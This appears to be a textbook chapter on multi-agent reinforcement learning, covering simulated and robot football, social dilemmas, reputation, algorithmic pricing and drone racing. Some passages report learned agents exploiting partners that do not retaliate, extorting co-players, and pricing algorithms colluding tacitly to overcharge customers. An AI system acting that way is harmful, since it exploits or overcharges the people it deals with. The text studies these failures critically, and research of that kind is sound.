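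Division of labour is defined as

1 − (time with both team-mates within 2 m of the ball) / (time with at least one within 2 m)

If at least one player is near the ball for 100 steps and both are there for 15 of them, the score is 0.85. The score would be a perfect 1 if one of the players spent the whole time lying at the far end of the pitch. A high score therefore rules out crowding but doesn't show that the second player is doing anything useful.

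Some of that evidence comes from passing. By the end, 6 percent of touches were passes, meaning that the next touch came from a team-mate at least 5 metres away. The share is low because a player who dribbles touches the ball many times before passing. Lucky deflections to a team-mate count as passes too, so Liu and colleagues also looked at where the receiver stood.

The researchers measured the players' positioning with off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic from the analysis of human football. It is high when a player without the ball controls a part of the pitch that a pass could reach and from which a goal is likely. Measured at the moment of each pass of 15 metres or more, it rose significantly during training. The reward never included this statistic, so the rise is good evidence that the players learned useful positioning because it helped them win.

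When the researchers split one agent's estimate of its future reward into the four sources at the end of training, running to the ball still contributed the most overall. Scoring contributed significantly only around a shot. A player can therefore spend most of a match pursuing a simple shaping reward and still take part in good team play, because the outer loop has kept the weights that lead to wins.

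### Moving one player and measuring the difference

Statistics from ordinary play can't show whether a player takes account of its team-mate. Two players might keep apart because each follows the ball in its own way. Liu and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time and measured what the policy did. They call the measure counterfactual policy divergence:

1. Take a starting position and record the probabilities that the policy assigns to the player's possible actions.
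2. Move one object, such as the team-mate, to a random place on the pitch and leave everything else alone.
3. Record the probabilities again.
4. Calculate how far the new probabilities differ from the old ones.
5. Repeat for many positions and take the average.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability / old probability)

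Suppose a player is equally likely to kick left or right. If moving the ball changes this to 80 and 20 percent, D is 0.193. If moving the team-mate changes it to 55 and 45 percent, D is 0.005. The ball's influence is about 38 times as large as the team-mate's, which is close to the real figure early in training.

In this example, though, the ball shifts the probabilities only six times as much as the team-mate does (30 points against 5). For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the drop from 40 times to less than 5 corresponds to a drop from about six times to two. That is still a large change, but "40 times" probably exaggerates how little the early players responded to each other.

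The method shows that a team-mate's position affects the policy, but not that the effect is cooperative. A player that swerved to avoid hitting its partner would also score above zero. The researchers also measured the effect only at the first step of a game, when the players have no shared history to respond to.

A second test, the passing probe, is more specific. It is a five-second game with two attackers and two defenders. One attacker, the passer, starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby. The other, the receiver, starts near the centre line, on the left or right wing with equal probability, and the defenders start in the middle. When the passer first kicks the ball forwards, the researchers record its sideways direction:

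score = ½ + ½ · sign(v) · sign(y)

Here v is the sideways speed of the ball and y is the receiver's sideways position, measured from the middle of the pitch. The score is 1 if the ball goes to the receiver's side and 0 if it goes to the other. A passer that ignored the receiver would average 0.5.

The trained passer kicked to the receiver's side 60 percent of the time, the same rate as a player who did so deliberately one time in five and otherwise kicked at random. That is not much passing for a situation the researchers designed to make passing attractive, but the probe may understate the skill because it does not count a pass that follows a few touches in another direction.

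The researchers also used the probe to check whether each attacker's estimate of future goals was higher when the ball travelled towards the receiver, and scored this from −1 to 1. The score was negative for roughly the first ten hours, perhaps because players who could not yet coordinate did better by keeping out of each other's way. It ended between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passer and receiver, meaning that their estimates tended to be higher when the ball went to the receiver's side. By then, the passer also sent the ball there somewhat more often.

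It is unclear how well this coordination would work with a different partner. In 2021, each team consisted of two copies of the same policy, so a player had only ever passed to a team-mate that would run where it would run itself. The evaluation matches introduced unfamiliar opponents but kept the copied team-mate. The players may therefore have learned a convention, a way of coordinating that works only with partners who learned the same one. This was less likely in 2019 because the teams were mixed.

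### What happens when parts of the training are missing

Liu and colleagues trained three populations under each of four schemes to find out which parts of the set-up mattered. The standard scheme produced the strongest players.

The second scheme kept the drills but rewarded only goals. Its players learned to score, but they could not get up after a fall, even though the motion-capture controller had learned from recordings of people getting up. They also moved slowly, perhaps to avoid falling.

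The third scheme kept the shaping rewards but dropped the drills. In two of its three populations, the players never learned to run and rolled across the pitch instead. In the third, they ran, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. These players did worse in matches than the ones who ran and kicked, so the rolling is a search gap. Liu and colleagues likewise call it a local optimum. The shaping reward did leave room for rolling, because it depended on speed towards the ball and not on how the body moved, much like the reward for the walkers of Heess and colleagues.

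The fourth scheme added two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a team-mate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. The players did worse overall than under the standard scheme. Their speed, ball control and ability to get up were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the opposing goal was about 30 percent lower.

A reward for passing gives agents an incentive to pass even when a shot would be better. The outer loop could in principle have set the weights of both new rewards to zero and recovered the standard scheme, so it also fell short of the best available result. Liu and colleagues suspect that 16 agents were too few to tune so many settings. With three populations per scheme, the exact ranking may be partly due to luck, but the result is a useful warning for anyone who plans to produce teamwork by rewarding behaviour that resembles it.

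### Football without fouls or throw-ins

The simulated game left out several rules of football. In the 2019 version, players moved through each other, which made fouls impossible. When the ball left the pitch, the simulator put it back a short distance inside, without penalizing the team that had kicked it out. In the 2021 version, players' bodies collided, but there were still no fouls, and handling the ball was legal. The ball bounced off the touchlines and goal lines as if they were walls, but players could run across these lines.

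These rules change which tactics work best. Suppose six out of ten passes along the wing reach a team-mate and the other four cross the line. Under the real rules, the team loses the ball on those four. If the ball rebounds instead and the team recovers half of them, it keeps the ball eight times out of ten. A policy trained in the simulator will therefore favour risky passes near the line more than the real rules would justify, and it may learn to play the ball off the wall on purpose. Liu and colleagues mention that possibility and allow it.

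The lack of fouls has a similar effect. The players learned to withstand pushes and to fight for the ball at close quarters, and nothing in the specification gives them a reason to be gentle. An opponent on the ground cannot defend, so knocking one over would be good play if a player could do it without losing much. The players also never tire and can locate the ball precisely whichever way they face, which the researchers think may explain why they don't run backwards or hang back.

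All of these are specification gaps if the goal is football as people play it. But the researchers wanted to study how movement and teamwork fit together, and deliberately left the rules out so that play would not keep stopping. A wall around the pitch does little harm for that purpose. It would matter more to anyone using the trained players' tactics as advice for a real team.

### Football on real robots

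Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small humanoids in simulation to play one against one, which involves no team play. They then ran the policy on real robots. Fast gaits and hard kicks stressed the knees enough to break gears, so the researchers penalized high knee torques. They also rewarded an upright posture, because leaning forward made the simulated players faster but made the real ones fall over.

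Work on individual skills has continued. Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, trained one policy to trap, dribble and shoot on a real humanoid with 25 joints. A separate command selects the skill, and each skill has its own style reward based on recorded human movement. In a simulated test, the robot had to trap the ball, dribble past three waypoints and shoot. It succeeded in 81.7 percent of attempts, compared with 45.6 percent for the best alternative method.

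A version trained on the same task rewards without any recordings learned to trap the ball but never completed the dribble, which fits what happened to the simulated humanoids without drills. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in an average of 72.5 percent of attempts across four tasks. In the simulated test, a program written by the researchers controlled when to switch skills, so the system did not learn even the tactics of a single player.

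The division is just as clear in a championship team. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026), in *B-Human '26*, describe the software of a team from Bremen that won every football competition it entered in 2026. Its robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning. People programmed the team play, in several layers:

- **Tactics.** Each tactic lists positions on the field, and the robots choose between tactics by majority vote.
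- **Positions.** An algorithm assigns robots to positions so that the longest distance any of them has to cover is as short as possible.
- **The ball.** One robot normally goes for the ball while the others keep their places in the formation.
- **Passing.** For each team-mate, the software multiplies the estimated chance that a pass arrives by the estimated chance of a goal from there, and it considers a pass only if the result beats a direct shot.

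For example, if a pass has a 70 percent chance of arriving and the receiver has a 40 percent chance of scoring, the pass is worth 0.28 and is better than a direct shot with a 20 percent chance. The simulated humanoids of 2021 had to learn all of this from match results, and they needed more than a day of training before they stopped crowding the ball. Here a programmer prevents most crowding with one line of the role assignment. When the robots' estimates of the ball's position differ, the designers chose to risk sending two robots after it rather than none.

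This approach also scaled to eleven-a-side play at RoboCup 2026, where the team played what Hasselbring and colleagues call the world's first such match between humanoid robots. They credit their success both to the older team software and to the new walking and kicking skills, which let the robots reach the ball first and pass accurately. The results don't show how much each contributed, but people designed the team play.

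Other researchers have also tried to have robots learn the tactics, so far in simulation. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments*, Taourirte and Mia (2025) trained teams of four simulated robots that choose between ready-made actions such as turning, moving forward and shooting. They report a passing accuracy of 92.3 percent. The robots earn rewards for being close to the ball, controlling it and, when a team-mate has it, being near the opposing goal. The reward formula therefore directly encourages good attacking positions, which was not true of the 2021 humanoids' positioning.

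Read literally, the printed formula also penalizes scoring. It adds up the separate rewards, including 1 for a goal, and sets the total reward to 1/(−log of the sum), which is negative whenever the sum is above 1. A sum of 0.5 gives a reward of about 1.4, while a goal that raises the sum to 1.5 gives about −2.5. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained robots averaged almost six goals a match.

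## Self-interested agents that learn to cooperate

Both simulated footballers on a team gained from a goal, which gave them a reason to work together. In other settings, each agent has its own reward, and the designers hope for a good collective result that isn't part of any agent's reward. Suppose each boat in a fishing fleet is rewarded for its own catch. The designers also want fish to be left next year, but a boat gets all the reward for an extra fish and bears only a small share of the resulting loss in future catches.

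Self-interested agents can face a social dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. Designers who control every agent can close the specification gap by rewarding each one based on the group's total reward, but they don't have that option when the agents belong to different owners.

### When cooperation pays

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are:

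| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 point apiece when they could have had 3. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these conditions to define a social dilemma:

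R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here turn-taking averages 2.5 points per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma involves both greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and fear of being exploited (P > S).

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the other player cooperates until it meets a single defection and then defects for ever. With discount factor γ, the two possible returns are

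cooperate for ever: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

defect now: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.5, both choices return 6. At 0.9, cooperating returns 30 and defecting returns 14, while at 0.3, cooperating returns 4.3 and defecting returns 5.4.

The calculation assumes that the game has no known last round and that the other player retaliates. Against a player that always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 in every round, so defection is the best reply at any discount factor. Patient players can therefore settle into either lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

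### Why independent learners often defect anyway

Untrained agents and their partners choose more or less at random. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does, defecting earns an average of 3 points and cooperating earns 1.5, so both agents learn to defect. Once they do, an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. Neither agent has met a partner that retaliates, so neither has had a chance to learn that defecting can reduce its later rewards.

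Better learning algorithms do not help by themselves. As Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out, modern policy gradient methods still raise only each agent's own return. One remedy is to let agents reward or penalise each other, but the size of the incentive then matters. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires

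x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

For the payoffs above, x must be at least 1. If the designers multiply every payoff by 100, the dilemma stays the same, but a token worth 1 is far too small.

Altmann and colleagues propose a method, DRIVE, that bases the size of the incentive on the agents' rewards. An agent that did at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours, which compare it with their own recent average. In the simplest case, a defector reports 5, its victim has averaged 0, and the defector gives the victim the difference. The defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 5, so defecting no longer gives an advantage. The researchers prove that this exchange favours mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at any scale of payoffs, but not that agents will learn to cooperate. The method also relies on honest reports, since a defector that understated its reward would hand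 over less. Because the designers have changed the reward each agent receives, the resulting cooperation is only partly emergent.

### Gathering apples and hunting in pairs

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single action. Leibo and colleagues wanted to study cases in which an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect, so they built two small grid worlds and trained two agents in each with deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

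In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game after two hits. Hits earn no points, so any aggression the agents learn is emergent. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long removed agents stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer.

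In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, it gets a reward. If the other wolf is nearby, both get a larger reward. The wolves made more joint captures when the bonus for them was larger or when the radius that counted as nearby was wider. They learned to hunt together in two ways. Sometimes they met first and then set off, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

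To check that these were social dilemmas, the researchers labeled policies trained in peaceful settings "cooperate" and policies trained in aggressive ones "defect". They then played the policies against each other and put the average scores in a payoff table. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced some.

A larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger network learned the harder skill. An agent in Gathering may therefore be peaceful only because it hasn't learned to aim well. That is a search gap, so its peacefulness is a weak reason to trust it after more training.

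Agents that cared more about the future defected more in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma calculation, patience supports cooperation because defection brings retaliation later, but in Gathering, attacking a rival gives the agent time alone with the apples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chasing a rival means giving up 2 apples now to get 3 extra apples 20 steps later. Those 3 apples are worth 0.36 apples now at γ = 0.9 and 2.45 at γ = 0.99, so only the more patient agent gains by chasing.

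### Twelve agents and a shared stock of apples

In the Gathering game, apples grow back however many the agents take. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on what the agents leave behind. The chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

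| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A picked apple regrows in about 10 steps on average in a full patch, but takes about 100 if only one apple remains beside it. A stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. When other agents are present, an agent has less reason to hold back because a neighbour can take whatever it leaves.

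An individual agent's return says little about how such a group is doing, so the researchers tracked four measures. Efficiency is the total reward, sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, and peace falls with the time agents spend removed from the game after being hit by a beam. Equality is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. If two agents collect 90 and 10 apples, E is 1 − 160/400 = 0.6.

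For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting. Each agent had learned to do better for itself given what the others did, but at the worst point they stripped the whole map by about the middle of an episode, and each collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting at random.

From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its original level, because the agents learned to fire the beam at each other. A hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so an agent hit 20 times misses half the episode. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. In a comparison without the beam, harvesting ended up much less sustainable.

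The agents succeeded on efficiency and sustainability, but peace declined steadily as those two measures rose, so it is debatable whether they cooperated. A designer who had asked only for a large, lasting harvest would have got it, but through behavior that few people would choose for a fishing fleet.

The beam also let agents keep others out of a territory. When only one of 12 agents could fire, it took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which mostly depleted the rest of the map. When all could fire, maps with walled, single-entrance regions led to more inequality than open maps. The first agent to learn to guard a region gained a lead, which faded on one walled map but persisted on another where one region was richer than the others.

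Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that fire with policies that don't. Late in training, an individual agent got a higher return by firing, no matter how many others did not fire, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not fire.

### Strangers as a test

A group of agents that share apples well among themselves may fail when a new agent joins. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests for this. Each test combines a game with a background population of agents that the researchers trained separately. The agents under test may train on the game without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test and cannot learn during it.

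In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode they are the minority, and tests often check whether they can pick up the conventions of the group they have joined. A universalization test fills every place with copies of a single policy, which exposes an agent that does well only because others do the work.

The score is the average return of the tested agents. The test draws these agents independently from their population, so a team with fixed roles may end up with two of one specialist and none of another. Leibo and colleagues penalise fixed roles deliberately, because they want division of labour to arise from how the agents respond to each other during the test.

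They found that training agents on the group's total reward often made them less robust to unfamiliar agents than training each on its own reward. A plausible reason is that agents with a shared reward rarely meet others that try to exploit them, and so never learn to respond. Sharing reward is the obvious fix for a social dilemma, but it can thus make agents transfer less well to new partners. The background agents used in the tests were also trained with reinforcement learning, so a good score is weaker evidence about human partners, who may behave in ways that none of those agents did.

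### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Meeting varied partners may be good training as well as a good test. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

Each learning agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed player. Each fixed player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the learner which kind of partner it faces. Its network has a memory of all the earlier rounds in the game, so the learner can work out what its partner is like and adjust without changing its parameters.

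The researchers tried two learning algorithms, a standard policy gradient method and predictive policy improvement. The second trains a network to predict how games continue, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions with better predicted results. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the fixed players from training, and the learners ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, this change also meant that the network first learned from random play instead of games between fixed players. Mutual defection also resulted when the researchers kept the fixed players but told each learner at the start whom it was facing. So varied partners are not enough, and the learner also needs a reason to work out its partner's behaviour during the game.

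The explanation runs through extortion. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2, whatever the partner does. Suppose an extortioner always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 60 percent of the time after its partner cooperates. Each act of cooperation costs the partner 1 point now and brings in 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average in the next round. With little discounting, a partner that adapts will cooperate every time. It then averages 0.2 points per round while the extortioner averages 1.4. (The 60 percent is an invented figure.)

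Weis and colleagues tested this chain one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against fixed players, and it learned to adapt to each one within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation and took the larger share of the reward. Finally, they paired two such extorting agents and let them keep learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within games and then through updates to their parameters, until they mostly cooperated.

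That last step was less reliable with the standard algorithm. Its agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The extortioner trained with this algorithm had also earned more from its frozen victim, about 1.25 points per round compared with 0.9 for the predictive method. The researchers suspect that it had found a complicated adversarial strategy, perhaps similar to that of the fallen blocker that confused the simulated runner.

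Once the agents had identified a fixed player that did not retaliate, they often defected against it. An agent trained this way might well exploit a person who always cooperates. Designers who want everyone treated fairly would still have a gap in their specified objective, even though the agents' scores against each other look excellent.

The experiments used small networks and a single two-player game, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The researchers also supplied partners for half of the training games, and those partners are part of the specification, like the hurdles in Heess and colleagues' work.

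### Reputation without preset rules

Retaliation works when the same two agents keep meeting. In a larger group, an agent may rarely meet the same partner again, and reputation can replace personal experience. Researchers have usually written the rules of reputation themselves, such as that helping someone earns a good reputation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the agents learn those rules from the game's rewards.

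In the COOPER method, each agent rates every other agent from −1 to 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a network. One part of its policy combines the neighbours' ratings with its own. Another revises its rating of a partner after they play, based on their last two meetings. A third chooses whether to cooperate. In the main game, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 and raises its partner's by 0.5.

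A single COOPER agent adapted well to players with preset rules. Among agents that defected against anyone with a reputation below 0.5, it cooperated until its reputation was high enough for them to cooperate with it. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with players that cooperated unconditionally, much as the agents of Weis and colleagues took advantage of partners that did not retaliate.

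When all the agents had to learn from scratch, the results depended heavily on the conditions. These tests used scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many links and most have few:

| Condition | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| 10 agents that may distort their gossip | 0.47 |
| 10 agents, all reputations start at 1 | 0.38 |
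| 10 agents, all reputations start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, reputations start at random | 0.48 |

In the first four rows, reputations started at 0. The 0.726 figure therefore comes from the best of four starting values, in the smallest group, with honest gossip. Song and colleagues suggest that news travels too slowly in larger groups, where the average distance between agents rises from about 1.6 links to about 3. The larger groups also had no more training steps than the small one, so longer training might narrow the difference. COOPER still cooperated more than the comparison methods at every size.

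When everyone was linked to everyone, an odd rule emerged in which an agent lowers its partner's reputation by about 1 after cooperating and raises it by about 1 after defecting. The agent cooperates with partners whose reputation is above −0.3 and defects against those below −0.6. Two agents following this rule start with reputations of 0, so both cooperate and earn 0.2 each. Their reputations then drop to −1, so both defect and earn nothing. This returns their reputations to 0, and the cycle repeats. Each agent averages 0.1 per round, half of what steady cooperation would earn.

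Song and colleagues call this an equilibrium and show that an agent gains nothing by defecting once and then returning to the rule. But under their published rules, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a partner that always defects would collect 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round, without facing retaliation. Gossip in the full system might catch such a partner, but it isn't part of the two-player argument. It also seems generous to call the number a reputation, since it records only whose turn it is to be helped, not how the partner behaved.

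### When valuing the future keeps cooperation stable

These experiments show cooperation under particular settings, but not how far those settings could change. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use algebra to derive conditions under which a policy profile (one policy for each agent) is stable. They calculate the return from every action, assuming everyone follows the profile afterwards. If the prescribed action is strictly the best for every agent in every situation, the profile is stable under the two learning methods they study, and small disturbances die out.

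In one game, an agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. If both agents respond to any defection by never cooperating again, cooperation is stable when the discount factor γ is greater than c/b. But learning agents sometimes act at random to explore, and a single accidental defection then ends cooperation for good. This pair of strategies therefore becomes unstable when agents explore little and value the future highly.

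A more forgiving rule is win-stay, lose-shift. An agent following it cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects if they differed. If one agent defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. Defecting once earns b and then 0, while cooperating in both rounds earns (b − c)(1 + γ), so cooperation is stable if γ > c/(b − c).

However, forgiveness sustains cooperation only when the payoffs are suitable. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, a defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round. Any discounting of future rewards makes the defection worthwhile, so this rule cannot sustain cooperation with these payoffs, although permanent retaliation can.

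The future can also matter through reputation or through the environment. The last column below uses the values from the simulations:

| What a defector risks | Cooperation is stable if | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
| A bad reputation, which partners observe with probability q | γq > c/b | γ > 0.22 |
| A poorer environment, where the benefit falls from b₁ to b₂ | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ > 0.33 |
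| A poorer environment for a group of k agents | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) | k up to 4 |

In the last row, each contribution is multiplied by r₁ in good conditions or r₂ in poor ones, and the group shares the result equally. The limit is four agents at the simulations' discount factor of 0.999. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because each agent has less influence on the environment.

Agents may never reach cooperation even when it is stable, because universal defection is often stable too. The simulated agents started from universal defection and escaped it because each update used a small batch of experience, so chance variation occasionally pushed them into cooperation. This variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a related game with two stable outcomes, large batches left the agents stuck in defection. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, failed to reach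 the later strategies when batches were too small.

Geng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate when they care enough about the future. In their games, defection brings a later loss through retaliation, a bad reputation or a poorer environment. In Gathering, which has no such built-in loss, patience made agents more aggressive. Geng and colleagues' formulas make the required link explicit, but they cover only agents that distinguish a handful of situations. Their reputation rules are also preset, unlike those in COOPER.

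### When the designers do not want cooperation

Two shops that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Cooperation raises the shops' profits by making their customers pay more. If each shop uses a learning algorithm rewarded for profit to set its prices, the algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement or instruction to do so.

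In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied self-interested Q-learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own as well, and both then gradually raised their prices again, a pattern of retaliation and forgiveness that no one had programmed.

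Firms are probably patient enough to sustain cooperation. A firm that discounts profits by 5 percent a year and changes prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per round, far above any threshold in this section.

Training time is a more serious objection. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in the simulated market, and at one price change per hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. The market was also unusually simple, with a few sellers using the same algorithm and demand that followed fixed rules. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first, but the algorithms would face unfamiliar competitors once deployed, and a convention learned with one partner may fail with another.

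The 2026 results somewhat weaken the objection about time. Weis and colleagues' agents needed long training, but afterwards they adapted to an unfamiliar partner within a game of 100 rounds. A pricing algorithm trained against many simulated rivals might do the same. This is speculation, since the experiment did not involve pricing, and real markets have more sellers, changing demand and competitors whose profits are hidden.

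High prices can also arise without retaliation. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners can cooperate most of the time even in a game with no memory of earlier rounds, where defection always has the higher payoff. This happens when the agents start with optimistic estimates and explore too little to correct them. Cooperation disappears once the exploration rate exceeds 1 − √(c/b), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. This threshold is about 29 percent when the benefit is twice the cost.

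Pricing algorithms can overcharge customers because they have misjudged the value of undercutting rivals, or because they have correctly learned that a price cut will bring retaliation. More exploration would fix the first problem but might not fix the second, so a regulator would want to see what happens after a forced price cut before choosing a remedy.

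## Racing drones that learn to overtake and give way

Racing drones compete for position, but they all benefit from avoiding collisions, because a crash usually takes both drones out of the race. How well they avoid each other depends heavily on the opponents they trained against. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing policies in simulation and flew them on real 220-gram drones. Each race is three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the drone's own position and motion, the corners of the next two gates, and the relative position and speed of every rival. It then sets the drone's thrust and turning rates.

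### A penalty for the last few centimetres

In slightly simplified notation, the reward for each step of 0.02 seconds is

r = (d₀ − d₁) − 0.005·‖ω‖ + 0.01·(N + 1 − k)/N − p

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, ω is the turning rate, N is the number of drones and k is the drone's current place in the race. The last term is a penalty for closeness:

p = (1 + 0.01v) · exp(−7(x − 0.1)/0.1) if x < 0.2, and 0 otherwise

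Here v is the drone's speed and x is the distance to the nearest rival in metres, with 0.1 as the collision distance. At 20 metres per second, a drone flying straight at a gate earns 0.4 points per step for progress. The penalty at that speed is:

| Distance to the nearest rival | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 20 cm or more | 0 |
| 15 cm | 0.04 |
| 12 cm | 0.30 |
| 10 cm | 1.20 |

The penalty exceeds the reward for progress only when the drones are less than about 12 centimetres apart. The reward for rank is also small. Being first of four instead of second adds 0.125 points per second, the same as the reward for 12.5 centimetres of extra progress.

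A drone that collides usually loses far more reward from the episode ending than from the direct penalty. The penalty is a little over 1 point, but nine out of ten mid-air collisions also end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.985, a steady 0.4 points per step adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.985), or about 27 points of future reward, and a drone that crashes loses all of it. The simulated humanoids of Heess and colleagues had a similar reason not to fall.

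### Flying through another drone's air

A drone's propellers push air downwards, and this downwash disturbs any drone flying below. Geles and colleagues added a rough model of it to the simulator. At every step, each rotor emits 96 particles in a cone, with a starting speed of

√(T / 2ρA)

where T is the thrust, ρ is the density of air and A is the area the propeller sweeps. For these drones, that comes to about 7 metres per second when hovering and 18 at full thrust. The particles spread out and slow down, and the simulator uses the nearest ones to work out the wind on each drone.

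To test what the downwash model contributes, the researchers flew two drones in circles, with one drone half a metre above the other and a reward for keeping to 2.5 metres per second. The lower drone started slightly behind. When its policy had been trained without downwash, its height varied as it followed the upper drone. With downwash in training, it sped up, moved ahead of the disturbed air and held its height.

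This overtaking is emergent, since the reward penalised any departure from the set speed and had no term for downwash. The incentive to overtake came from the simulated air, so the same reward formula would have produced different behaviour in a simulator without downwash.

### Five ways to train a racer

Geles and colleagues compared five training methods:

- **Alone.** The drone flies without rivals and cannot observe any.
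- **Together.** Four drones learn at the same time in the same races, each with its own policy.
- **Against past selves.** The drone races saved copies of its own earlier policies.
- **In a league.** Three quarters of the time, opponents are past selves. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four of which trained alone and 16 of which come from drones that trained together.
- **In a league without the attention encoder.** The encoder is a part of the network that turns observations of any number of rivals, in any order, into a summary of fixed size. This version receives a plain list with ten places instead, and fills the empty ones with zeros.

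Recent past selves are chosen more often than older ones. Once there are 55 saved copies, the newest is about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest, but the oldest still appears occasionally, as it did for Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers.

League training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor. At first the rivals were invisible and the drone could fly through them, and the gates were twice their normal size. This let the drone learn to fly the course before it had to deal with rivals.

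### Races against a champion

In the real races, league-trained drones flew against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. The measure was average race completion, the share of the 21 gates that a racer passes before crashing.

| Race | League-trained drones | Human champion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the course | 100% (13 runs) | 100% (10 runs) |
| One drone against the champion | 100% (5 races) | 53% (5 races) |
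| Three drones against the champion | 92% (4 races) | 58% (4 races) |

In the five duels, the champion passed 56 of a possible 105 gates. The drones finished ahead of him in every race except one, in which two drones collided and he took second place. In races without a human, the completion rate was 100 percent with two or three drones and 91 percent with four.

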